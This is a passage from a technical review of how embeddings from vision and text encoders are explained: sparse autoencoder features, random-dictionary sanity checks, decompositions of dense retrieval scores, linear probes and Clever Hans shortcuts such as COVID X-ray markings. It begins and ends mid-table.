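| High and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| High and low activation, plus edits | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

A written description did only slightly better than guessing on birds and cars, so the short labels that papers attach to SAE features may leave out much of what the features respond to. The edits helped in most cases, but adding pictures that barely activate the feature helped more and is much easier. Gu and colleagues also excluded features that were active on many pictures or mostly on backgrounds, and these features may be harder to describe.

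Moving an embedding in any direction will probably change the picture, so a visible change alone doesn't prove that a feature represents a concept. Gu and colleagues also ran the edited picture through the encoder again to check whether the feature's activation changed as intended. It moved in the right direction in 64.4% of cases for patch features and 87.0% for class-token features, which they changed through a combination of patch features. They attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAEs and the image decoder.

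### Missing parents and misplaced features

If an SAE has a feature for "dog" and another for "husky", both should be active on a picture of a husky, but the TopK rule makes this less likely. In the first worked example, "husky in the snow" explained the embedding (3, 4) by itself, so "dog" and "snow" were inactive even though the picture showed both. Researchers call this feature absorption. A user who searched for dogs by looking for an active "dog" feature would miss the huskies.

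In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in six types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). They linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. A standard TopK SAE trained on CLIP embeddings had about 2,120 linked features, a third of its dictionary, but only 80 were at the third level of the hierarchy or deeper. An SAE that learns to reconstruct each embedding at several levels of sparsity had 3,341 linked features, with 1,147 at the third level or deeper.

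Absorption also occurred in a milder form. When a general feature and a specific one were both active, the general one was often weaker, and its strength did not reliably rise with the specific one's. Forcing a hierarchy on the SAE kept the two active together, but the resulting groups made little sense, and many features meant to be specific were broader than the general ones above them.

The trends were similar for CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4, so Grandien and colleagues trace the problems to the way SAEs are trained. However, the content of the hierarchies depended on the encoder. In CLIP, a feature for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it. These have little in common visually, so the grouping probably comes from the captions CLIP learned from.

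The place in an image where a feature is active can also mislead. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) compared each feature's activations on the patches shared by two crops of the same picture, offset by one patch. A feature that responds to the content of a patch should be active on the same shared patches in both crops. In three CLIP encoders, between 15% and 32% of the features moved too far to count as local. These features were active mainly on a few patches with unusually long vectors. Earlier research had found that such patches store information about the whole image. A heatmap of such a feature shows where the encoder stored the information, which may be an empty patch of background.

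Ro and colleagues then removed each group of features from the embeddings and trained new probes. In the smallest CLIP encoder, removing the local features reduced classification accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9% and the score for dividing a picture into labelled regions from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the others changed these scores by less than one point, but the comparison is uneven because the local group was more than twice as large. In the encoder with the highest resolution, removing local features raised classification accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so a feature's locality doesn't reliably predict its usefulness.

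### How well does a random dictionary do?

Olson and colleagues used random directions as a control, and Klotz and colleagues used untrained SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. If the usual tests detect learned concepts, these SAEs should score much worse than ordinary ones.

Most of the experiments used language models. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2. The first column is the share of variation that the SAE reproduces. The second is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the most relevant feature, where chance is 0.5. The third measures how well one can change a single fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others.

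| SAE | Variation reproduced | One-feature probe | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| SAE encoder weights fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model's descriptions of features kept close to random directions were also nearly as accurate as its descriptions of fully trained features (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In an SAE with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

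But the version that comes closest to the trained SAE is not very random. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Under this rule, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore have moved these directions a long way towards real concepts. When the directions were fixed, the SAE reproduced much less of the variation and edited facts less well, though the one-feature probe still did almost as well. Even then, the SAE could learn when to activate each feature.

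Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them, with some directions much more common than others. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another type recovered only three of the 3,200 despite reproducing about 67% of the variation. An SAE can therefore find the true directions, but users can't tell from a low reconstruction error whether it has.

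For image encoders, they compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP only by looking at the pictures that activated each SAE's features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The editing test by Klotz and colleagues is better evidence because it compares trained and untrained SAEs quantitatively and finds a large difference.

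Chiaburu and colleagues' results also suggest that some dictionaries barely change during training. For their simplest type of SAE, the largest cosine between any two directions was 0.3146 on all three datasets with DINOv2, and 0.2111 in all six tests with the other two encoders. Such exact agreement would be unlikely if training had changed the whole dictionary. At least the two closest directions probably kept their random starting values, but the agreement is only weak evidence about the rest.

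### The model's own concepts, or products of the dictionary?

Many researchers hope that SAE features are the units the encoder itself uses to represent the world. The best evidence for this is that the features contain information the SAE could only have got from the encoder. The SAE is trained without captions, so its grouping of billiard tables with swimming pools, which share the word "pool", must come from the encoder. Random directions almost never match a whole WordNet category, and untrained features don't follow edits to a picture.

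The case against is that the same embedding can be divided in different ways. One dictionary represented the embedding (3, 4) as one concept, and another represented it as two. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random weights. If a feature appears in one training run and not in the next, it's hard to argue that the encoder relies on it as a unit. The absorption of "dog" by "husky" also looks like a product of the TopK rule, since using one feature instead of two leaves room for others.

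Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish between translating one model's embeddings into another's and matching the two models' SAE features one to one. They found that successful translation did not reliably bring successful matching, so two SAE dictionaries can carry the same information without containing the same concepts.

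Training the SAEs together improved matching, and as little as 1% of the data had to consist of paired examples. In a human study, participants saw pictures that activated a feature in one model and had to choose the corresponding set from another. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned features as for features from SAEs trained without alignment. The embeddings therefore seem to contain shared concepts, but ordinary SAE training doesn't reliably find them.

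There is good evidence that trained SAE features contain real information about the encoder, but much weaker evidence that they are the encoder's own basic units. A user can reasonably say that an embedding contains information about whales if a whale feature is active and responds when whales are removed from the picture. It is riskier to say that the embedding consists of the 32 active concepts, or that it doesn't contain "dog" because the dog feature is inactive. Training a second SAE with a different initialization or dictionary size is a simple way to find out which parts of an explanation depend on the dictionary.

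### Choosing the parts in advance

Some methods avoid this dispute by choosing the parts of the embedding before training. One is PXGL-GNN, a 2025 method for graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It samples small pieces of a graph that follow known patterns, such as paths and cycles, and learns an embedding for each pattern. The embedding of the whole graph is a weighted sum of the pattern embeddings, and the weights indicate how much each pattern contributes. The method works with or without labels.

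Each part has a known meaning here because the researchers chose the patterns. But the weights are comparable only if the pattern embeddings have similar lengths. For example, if cycles have the embedding (4, 0) and a weight of 0.25, and trees have the embedding (0, 1) and a weight of 0.75, the sum is (1, 0.75), so cycles contribute more despite their smaller weight. The method also can't discover a pattern missing from the list, and it explains embeddings that it learned itself, whereas an SAE can be trained on the output of an existing encoder.

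## Can the results of an embedding-based search system be explained?

Like the photo search engine in the first section, a dense retrieval system compares a query's embedding with stored embeddings. It ranks documents by the dot product or cosine between their embeddings and the query's.

The encoder usually starts as a language model trained on unlabelled text, for instance by predicting hidden words. Developers then train it on pairs of queries and relevant passages. The loss is often similar to SimCLR's, with a query and its passage in place of two views of an image. The original version of Contriever, a widely studied encoder, learns from unlabelled text alone. Most search encoders are shaped by people's judgements of relevance, but they still output embeddings.

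The explanation target is therefore a score or a ranking, and not a class. Someone who asks why a document came up is asking about its score. Someone who asks why it came above another document is asking about the difference between two scores. For a query embedding $q$ and document embeddings $d$ and $d'$, this is

$$q\cdot d - q\cdot d' = q\cdot(d-d')$$

Whatever the two documents' embeddings have in common adds equally to both scores, so it doesn't explain why one document ranks above the other. If both describe snow to the same extent, for example, snow may account for much of each score but doesn't affect their order. A document's rank also depends on the rest of the collection. Adding a thousand pages that match the query better moves the document down a thousand places without changing its score.

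### Keyword scores and imitations of them

In keyword search, the score is its own explanation. The standard method, BM25, adds up one contribution per query word. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, give the formula as

$$\mathrm{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\log\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1K_D}$$

$N$ is the number of documents and $n(t)$ is the number that contain the word $t$, so the first factor is larger for rarer words. The second factor grows with $f(t,D)$, the number of times $t$ occurs in the document, but each repetition adds less. $K_D$ is 1 for a document of average length and larger for longer ones, and $k_1$ is a constant.

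Suppose that 9 of 1,000 documents contain "husky", 99 contain "snow", and $k_1$ is 1.2. In a document of average length that contains "husky" once and "snow" three times, "husky" contributes 4.65 to the score and "snow" contributes 3.46. The user can see that the rarer word counted for more, even though it occurs less often in the document.

BM25 can't match different words with the same meaning. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, give the example of a query about the "womb" whose answer uses "uterus". They used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with 6,980 test queries, and for 988 of these queries BM25 failed to place the right passage among its first 1,000 results. Dense retrieval finds some of these passages, but its score is a sum over unlabelled coordinates.

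Some researchers approximate the dense retriever's ranking with something people can read. Park and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Llordes and colleagues that searches for an "equivalent query", a set of keywords that makes a keyword engine reproduce the dense retriever's results. An earlier method uses axioms of information retrieval, which concern properties such as how often the query's words occur and how close together they are. It turns each axiom into a preference between two documents, then trains a simple model to predict the dense retriever's order from these preferences.

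Both methods describe the ranking without examining how the system produced it, and two systems can produce the same ranking for different reasons. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *IMRNNs*, add that an equivalent keyword query becomes less accurate the more the dense ranking differs from any ranking keywords could produce. Those are also the cases in which people have most reason to use dense retrieval.

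### What a list of shared features leaves out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer an explanation based on the embeddings themselves, since they rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. If a feature for uterine anatomy is active in both the query and the passage, it seems natural to list it as a reason for the match. Expanding the dot product of the two embeddings shows how much of the score the listed features account for.

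Let $w_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length one. The feature has activation $a_i$ in the query and $c_i$ in the document. Leaving aside the fixed offset that the SAE adds to every embedding,

$$q=\sum_i a_i w_i + r,\qquad d=\sum_j c_j w_j + s$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the reconstruction errors. Writing $\hat q$ and $\hat d$ for the two sums, the score is

$$q\cdot d=\underbrace{\sum_i a_i c_i}_{\text{shared features}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j}a_i c_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)}_{\text{cross terms}}+\underbrace{\hat q\cdot s+r\cdot\hat d+r\cdot s}_{\text{error}}$$

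A list of shared features covers only the first sum. The offset adds further terms, some of which vary between documents.

The small SAE from the previous section shows what can go missing. It has the directions (1, 0) for "snow", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "husky in the snow", and keeps one feature per embedding. The query embedding (4, 3) activates "husky in the snow" at 4.8 and leaves an error of (1.12, −0.84). Here are its scores with three documents:

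| Document | Active feature | Shared features | Cross terms | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | husky in the snow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| (5, 0) | snow | 0 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 20 |
| (0, 5) | dog | 0 | 19.2 | −4.2 | 15 |

The snow document shares no features with the query, so the list would be empty, but their cosine is 0.8. Most of this score comes from a cross term, because the directions for "snow" and "husky in the snow" have a cosine of 0.6. Without the error, the dog document would score 19.2 and the snow document 14.4, so a search with the reconstructed embeddings would rank them in the wrong order.

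With 32 active features in each text, there are 1,024 products, and at most 32 of them come from shared features. If the feature directions were random, two of them would typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in a space of 768 dimensions, and the cross terms would largely cancel. But the directions for related concepts, such as dogs and huskies, are probably much closer than that.

In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) provide a rough measure of how much each omission reduces search quality. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of BGE, a public text encoder, and searched in three ways. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, averaged across queries. BEIR is a collection of search benchmarks that the SAEs had not trained on.

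| Search with | MS MARCO, 32 features | MS MARCO, 128 features | BEIR, 32 features | BEIR, 128 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.3605 | 0.3605 | 0.3699 | 0.3699 |
| Reconstructed embeddings | 0.2984 | 0.3455 | 0.2549 | 0.3407 |
| Shared features only | 0.2721 | 0.3306 | 0.2420 | 0.2981 |

Reconstruction removes the error terms, and using only the shared features also removes the cross terms and the offset. With 128 features on BEIR, restricting search to the shared features lowered the MRR more than reconstruction did. Kang and colleagues also helped these SAEs by adding a training loss that preserves the scores between queries and documents. When they trained only for reconstruction, search with 128 shared features reached just 0.2760 on MS MARCO.

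### Readable features or the original ranking?

Park and colleagues asked whether people could use SAE features to predict a dense retriever's ranking. They trained SAEs on the embeddings that an encoder called SimLM produced for MS MARCO passages and queries. For each feature, they gave a language model the 30 passages that activated the feature most and had it summarise in up to eight words what those passages had in common.

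Six graduate students in machine learning then judged 600 pairs of passages, identifying which passage in each pair SimLM ranked higher. They were given the query, both passages, and the descriptions and activations of the features in all three texts. They were right 90.3% of the time when both passages were relevant and among SimLM's first 1,000 results, 93.8% when both were relevant but only one was in the first 1,000, and 92.1% when SimLM had retrieved an irrelevant passage and missed a relevant one.

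Students who guessed would have been right half the time, but they could also have chosen by reading the passages. Park and colleagues do not report the accuracy of people who had only the texts. The best evidence that the features helped comes from the pairs in which SimLM preferred an irrelevant passage, because anyone choosing by relevance would usually have been wrong. Even on those pairs, the students could have compared the activations without understanding the descriptions.

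Park and colleagues took the features from an SAE with 32 active features because these were the most coherent. To test coherence, they gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.10, and SimLM's own coordinates scored 0.46. The table shows how coherence and search quality changed with the number of active features. Search quality is measured by MRR@10, which counts only the first ten results, and SimLM's original embeddings scored 0.411 on it.

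| Active features | MRR@10 with reconstructed embeddings | Rank correlation with the original order | Odd one out found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 0.928 | 0.859 |
| 48 | 0.338 | 0.936 | 0.829 |
| 64 | 0.347 | 0.949 | 0.808 |
| 128 | 0.371 | 0.959 | 0.764 |

With 32 features, the reconstructed embeddings lose a fifth of SimLM's MRR. Using 128 reduces the loss to a tenth, but the features are harder to interpret. The extra features probably include small corrections that improve the reconstruction without matching any concept people would recognise. Search with reconstructed embeddings from two other encoders, TAS-B and GTR-T5, also improved as the number of features grew, though not at every step.

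The students are over 90% accurate despite the loss in MRR because two passages picked at random from a long ranking are usually far apart, so a rough account of the scores is enough to order them. The rank correlation is high for the same reason. But MRR depends on the first few places, where scores are close together and a small error can change the order. A list of features may therefore explain why a passage is in the first thousand results, but not why it is first rather than fifth.

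In one of Park and colleagues' examples, for the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the first 1,000. They attribute the error to an immune-system feature that the wrong passage shared with the query, and to a virus feature that was active in the correct passage but not in the query.

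However, the right passage also shared two strong features with the query. If we multiply each shared feature's published activations in the query and the passage, then add up the products, the right passage gets about 35. The wrong one gets about 29, or 37 if two differently numbered features with the same description are the same feature. These sums are rough because the activations are weighted by rarity and the lists include only the strongest features. Still, such a small difference is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 1,000 places in the ranking. Much of the gap probably comes from weaker features, cross terms or the error.

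### Ranking by the features themselves

A search engine can avoid this mismatch by ranking documents by the features they share with the query. The shared features then account for the whole score, as matching words do in BM25. Park and colleagues built such an engine by replacing the words in a BM25-style formula with SAE features. It reached an MRR@10 of 0.343 with 32 active features and 0.368 with 128, compared with 0.183 for BM25. On the 988 queries for which BM25 had failed, the 128-feature version scored 0.143 and SimLM scored 0.185. The engine's index took up 1.27 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for SimLM's embeddings.

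These explanations are exact for the new engine, but using them to explain SimLM's results has the same problem as using an equivalent query. Both describe an imitation of SimLM, although the new engine is a much closer one.

Clavié and colleagues found that ranking by features doesn't have to make search worse. They trained SAEs on the vectors that encoders compute for individual tokens before combining them into one embedding. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 16 active per token, and learned only to reconstruct vectors from ordinary web text. They added up each feature's activations over a document and applied BM25 to the totals. This matched or beat ranking by cosine similarity for both single-vector encoders they tested. But token vectors contain information that the combined embedding may have lost, so the method's success doesn't mean that its features explain the embedding.

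In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs to reconstruct embeddings of medical text and to match queries with relevant passages. They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten. On CURE, the medical collection they trained on, ranking by SAE features instead of the original embeddings raised BGE's score from 53.1 to 57.1, with 64 active features. It lowered the score on each of five other medical datasets, for example from 77.2 to 68.8 on MIRIAD.

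Their analysis of a failed search shows how an exact list can explain a ranking. The query asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids, and how often. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, while the passage with the answer ranked 23rd, because the acne passage matched the features "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" more strongly. The passage with the answer matched better on "infant health", which was inactive in the acne passage, but it used neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". The four features that differed most between the passages made up 53% of one passage's cosine similarity and 35% of the other's, so a short list still leaves out much of the score.

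The feature names can also mislead. For a query about kidney stones and quality of life, one of the features favouring the right passage was named "pandemic impact". Neither the query nor the quoted passage mentions a pandemic, so the feature may respond to any discussion of impact.

Bouchacourt and Brison asked five medical experts to use a feature's description to predict whether the feature would be active on a passage. The experts' average answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, but the features came from the 60 that had scored best on an automated version of the test. Over a broader set of features, a language model's predictions correlated with the true labels at 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the other datasets.

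### Features found only in an elicited view

A document's main message or possible uses may affect its score without appearing as readable features. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to make them readable. They had a language model write three texts about each of 11,796 forum posts: a summary, a description of the post's purpose, and a set of questions and answers. For each type of text, they trained a small network to predict the text's embedding from the post's embedding. The network's output, which they call an elicited view, can be computed for any new document without generating any text.

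Xetrieval's SAE is trained on embeddings of queries, documents and the generated texts. An explanation lists each feature active in both the query and either the document's own embedding or at least one of its three elicited views. For a query about Marx's account of profit and a passage about surplus value, an ordinary SAE gave only general features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval added "Surplus value and capitalist profit", which was active in an elicited view but not in the passage's own embedding.

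Cai and colleagues tested the features by editing the document's original embedding. Erasing a feature removes the part of the embedding along its direction, and retaining a feature keeps only that part. For example, a document embedding (3, 4) and a query embedding (0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Erasing the "dog" direction (0, 1) from the document leaves (3, 0) and lowers the similarity to 0. Retaining it leaves (0, 4) and raises the similarity to 1.

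The seven datasets covered questions that require reasoning, ordinary questions, dialogue, news, tweets and arguments. On all seven, erasing Xetrieval's features lowered the similarity and retaining them raised it. On average, erasing them lowered the similarity more than erasing the same number of the ordinary SAE's shared features. Features active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect overall.

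A feature found only in an elicited view has zero activation in the document's own embedding, so it adds nothing to the shared-feature terms of the original score. It can affect that score only through the cross terms or the error. In the earlier example, "husky in the snow" is inactive in the snow document (5, 0), but erasing its direction still changes the embedding to (3.2, −2.4) and lowers the cosine with the query (4, 3) from 0.8 to 0.28. The drop is large because the direction is close to the query, and it does not depend on what an elicited view contains.

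A fair control would therefore erase features that are active in the query but in none of the document's four vectors. Cai and colleagues instead erased features that were inactive in the query, whose directions are less likely to point towards the query. They also did not separately erase the features found only in elicited views.

The Xetrieval paper used an untrained SAE as a control only when testing whether descriptions predicted which texts activated a feature. Xetrieval's descriptions did better than those of the ordinary SAE and the untrained one. The erasing test had no such control, although erasing an untrained SAE's active features might also lower the similarity if their directions are close to the query.

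Another of their results suggests that the views contain information the original score does not use. Adding the query's similarity with the three views to the original score raised the average NDCG@10 of e5-large, their main encoder, from 61.5 to 64.2, and from 31.5 to 37.9 on BRIGHT, the dataset of questions that require reasoning. If the views only repeated information the score already used, adding them should have changed the ranking very little. The small networks may also have learned what texts on a topic usually contain, and add it even when the document lacks it. A feature found only in a view is therefore a clue to what the document is about, but does not by itself explain the document's rank.

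### Using explanations to change the results

If features explain a ranking, changing them should alter the ranking in a predictable way. Kang and colleagues tested this with the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?" Increasing the activation of a feature for jobs and wages raised the number of related passages in the top five from two to three. Increasing the activation of a feature for learning and development raised the number of passages related to that topic from three to five.

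In a larger test, Bouchacourt and Brison found the feature that each query activated most and increased it in the documents relevant to that query. With a large enough increase, the MRR reached 1.0. They call the test closed-loop because they used the same relevant documents to choose which features to change and to measure how well the change worked. The test shows that changing features can move documents up the ranking, but not that a user could find the right feature without already knowing which documents are relevant.

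Finding the right feature is also harder when it has more than one meaning. For a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, one of the most active features was described as "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". It seems to respond to both the legal and tennis senses of "court", so increasing it to find legal advice might also return tennis results.

Cai and colleagues avoided circularity by choosing features on 30% of the queries and testing them on the rest. Suppressing the chosen features made search worse on most datasets, while amplifying them left it about the same or improved it. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of short tweets on many topics. The test used embeddings decoded from SAE features, so its baseline ranking already differed from the original.

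Saxena and colleagues build the explanation into the retriever. Their system, IMRNNs, leaves the encoder frozen and adds two small networks called adapters. It first shortens each embedding, for instance from 1,024 numbers to 256. One adapter then uses the query to compute a matrix $W_q$ and a vector $b_q$, which change every document embedding $d$ to

$$d_{\text{new}} = W_q d + b_q$$

The other adapter uses an average over the documents to change the query embedding. To explain a change, IMRNNs subtracts the old embedding from the new one, maps the difference back to 1,024 numbers and finds the words whose vectors in the encoder's vocabulary align most closely with the result.

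For the query "What currency is used in Mexico?", the adapters lowered the query's cosine similarity with a relevant passage from 0.94 to 0.87 and with a passage about weather from 0.39 to 0.05. The keywords for the relevant passage were "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico", but they describe only what the adapters changed. The relevant passage already led by 0.55 before the adapters were applied, and its final lead was 0.82, so two-thirds of the lead came from the base encoder and remains unexplained.

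The keywords are uncertain. Many vectors of 1,024 numbers reduce to the same 256 numbers, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm. It then compares that vector with the encoder's input vocabulary, though a direction there may not mean the same thing in the output embeddings. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that some keywords are noise, such as "Ridges" for the Mexican currency query. The adapters improve search. With e5-large-v2, they raised NDCG from 0.85 to 0.88 on MS MARCO and from 0.54 to 0.59 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages. But better rankings don't show that the keywords are accurate, and the evidence for the keywords consists of a few example queries.

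Explanations can also help improve the query. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (Garouani and Mothe, 2026) uses integrated gradients to measure how much each query word contributes to the scores of the top five results. A language model then uses these attributions to rewrite the query, clarifying the words with low scores. In the query "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" scored 0.648, "chicken" 0.217 and every other word less than 0.02. The rewritten query asked about ingredients.

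On finance questions, rewriting queries with guidance from attributions raised NDCG@10 from 0.356 to 0.366 for TCT-ColBERT, a dense retriever, while rewriting them without attributions lowered it to 0.324. For SPLADE, which ranks documents by learned word weights, attribution-guided rewriting lowered the score slightly, from 0.341 to 0.337. TCT-ColBERT's largest relative gain, from 0.577 to 0.636 on scientific claims, is doubtful because the printed NDCG values for the original queries match the mean average precision values at all five cutoffs, which suggests a copying error.

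Keeping only the words with above-average attributions made search much worse, with an NDCG@10 of 0.192 on the finance questions. Words with low attributions can still matter, perhaps because they affect how the encoder represents the others. The attributions explain the scores of whatever the retriever found, even if those results are wrong. If the top five results are wrong, the word that caused the error may have a high attribution, but the language model is prompted to preserve such words. Garouani and Mothe didn't test shuffled attributions, so some of the benefit may come from prompting the model to keep the rewritten query close to the original.

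### Searching for images

The expansion of the dot product doesn't depend on the input being text, so shared features, cross terms and error also make up the similarity between two photographs. Researchers have done much less work on explaining image search with SAE features, though. Clavié and colleagues describe one system from 2026, BM25-V, which applies BM25 to SAE features from an image encoder similar to CLIP. In *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, Meehan and Pauwels (2026) learn sparse embeddings from images and other content, but use them to recommend new items rather than to search.

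BM25-V uses the features only to select a shortlist, which the encoder's ordinary similarity score then ranks. If a search for a husky in the snow returned a wolf in the snow, the shared features could show exactly why the wolf was shortlisted. But its final rank would depend on the full dot product, including the cross terms and the error.

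## What do explanations of a downstream prediction leave out?

A search engine compares embeddings directly, but many other systems use only a probe's prediction. An explanation of that prediction covers only the part of the embedding that the probe uses. For a linear probe, we can calculate how large that part is.

The usual linear probe gives each class $k$ a score, $w_k\cdot h+b_k$, where $h$ is the embedding, $w_k$ is a vector of learned weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

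$$p_k=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}{\sum_j\exp(w_j\cdot h+b_j)}$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which changes nothing. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between scores:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_1}=(w_k-w_1)\cdot h+(b_k-b_1)$$

With 8 classes there are seven such differences, so the probe responds to at most seven directions in the embedding space. A ResNet-50 embedding typically has 2,048 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,041 at right angles to all seven directions. Moving the embedding within those dimensions changes none of the probabilities. A gradient heatmap of any class's probability is therefore a weighted sum of the heatmaps for the seven directions.

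Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which measure how dog-like the animal is, how snowy the scene is and how bright the picture is. A probe has the weights (1, 1, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 1, 0) for "cat". For the embedding (1, 3, 5), the scores are 4 and 2, and the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If the snow value changes from 3 to −3, the scores fall to −2 and −4, but the probability is still 0.88. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is only 0.49, so a search engine could return very different pictures for them.

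Directions that one task ignores can be useful for another. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) gives evidence of this from the projection head that developers discard after contrastive training. If the head is a single matrix $A$, the part of the embedding that it ignores is

$$h_n=h-A^{+}A\,h$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. This part has no direct influence on the contrastive loss. Yet on every dataset tested except ImageNet, it supported better classification than the head's output did. The full embedding was best of all.

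Counting directions can still exaggerate the gap. Seven random directions would capture about 0.3% of an embedding's squared length on average, but the probe's seven are trained to separate the classes, and embeddings may vary a lot along them. The ignored directions may also repeat information found in those seven, since both come from the same picture. The limit of seven is specific to a linear probe with 8 classes, while one with 1,000 classes can use 999 directions. A probe with hidden layers can use all 2,048, although for small changes to any one picture's embedding, its 8 probabilities still depend on at most seven directions.

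### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the same effect in encoders. They asked whether an encoder can place two pictures close together for a reason unrelated to what a user needs from them.

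Their first case was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined images from two sources. All the COVID-positive images came from a varied collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from a single institution, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

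The classifier had a class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative pictures) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH picture correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub pictures was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the negative ones.

Kauffmann and colleagues then analyzed PubMedCLIP itself with BiLRP, which divides a similarity score among pairs of image parts. In the pairs of COVID X-rays they show, the similarity came mainly from text and other markings on both images, not from the lungs. The analysis didn't use the classifier, the diagnoses or any record of where the images came from.

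*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, traces the flaw to CLIP, from which PubMedCLIP inherited it. The article calls such encoders a single point of failure because a flaw in one can affect every application built on it.

The 40% rate is imprecise because it represents ten of only 25 GitHub negatives in the test set, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. A classifier could also score well on this test set by recognising only the source, because all 70 COVID pictures came from GitHub and the other 45 negatives came from NIH. If it called every GitHub picture COVID and every NIH picture negative, its class-balanced accuracy would be 82%, not far below the real classifier's 88.6%. On GitHub pictures alone, it would score only 50%. The real classifier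 scored 75.2% on those pictures, which suggests that it had learned something beyond the source.

A user who knew the sources could have found the problem by computing accuracy for each one. Explaining the prediction would also have revealed it. In a supplement, Kauffmann and colleagues drew heatmaps for the classifier and found that it used annotations as evidence both for and against COVID. Markings in the upper right corner, where NIH images tend to have them, counted against COVID. GitHub negatives have different markings, which may be why the classifier so often got them wrong. BiLRP's advantage in this case is that it can reveal the flaw before anyone has trained a classifier.

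### Trucks with logos and fish with people

To test whether the effect was more general, Kauffmann and colleagues examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, all with a ResNet-50 architecture. For each encoder, they trained one linear probe to distinguish ImageNet's 8 kinds of truck and another to distinguish its 16 kinds of fish. By the argument above, each truck probe responds to at most 7 directions and each fish probe to at most 15.

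BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner of each, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. For photographs of people holding fish, all three encoders matched the people, with CLIP focusing on faces and the other two on bodies.

The researchers then tested whether these cues affected the probes. They inserted a similar logo into all 400 truck test pictures, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. For the fish, they selected the pictures with people and reweighted them so that no class dominated. The table shows accuracy in percent. The supervised network has the same architecture but learned from ImageNet's labels.

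| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
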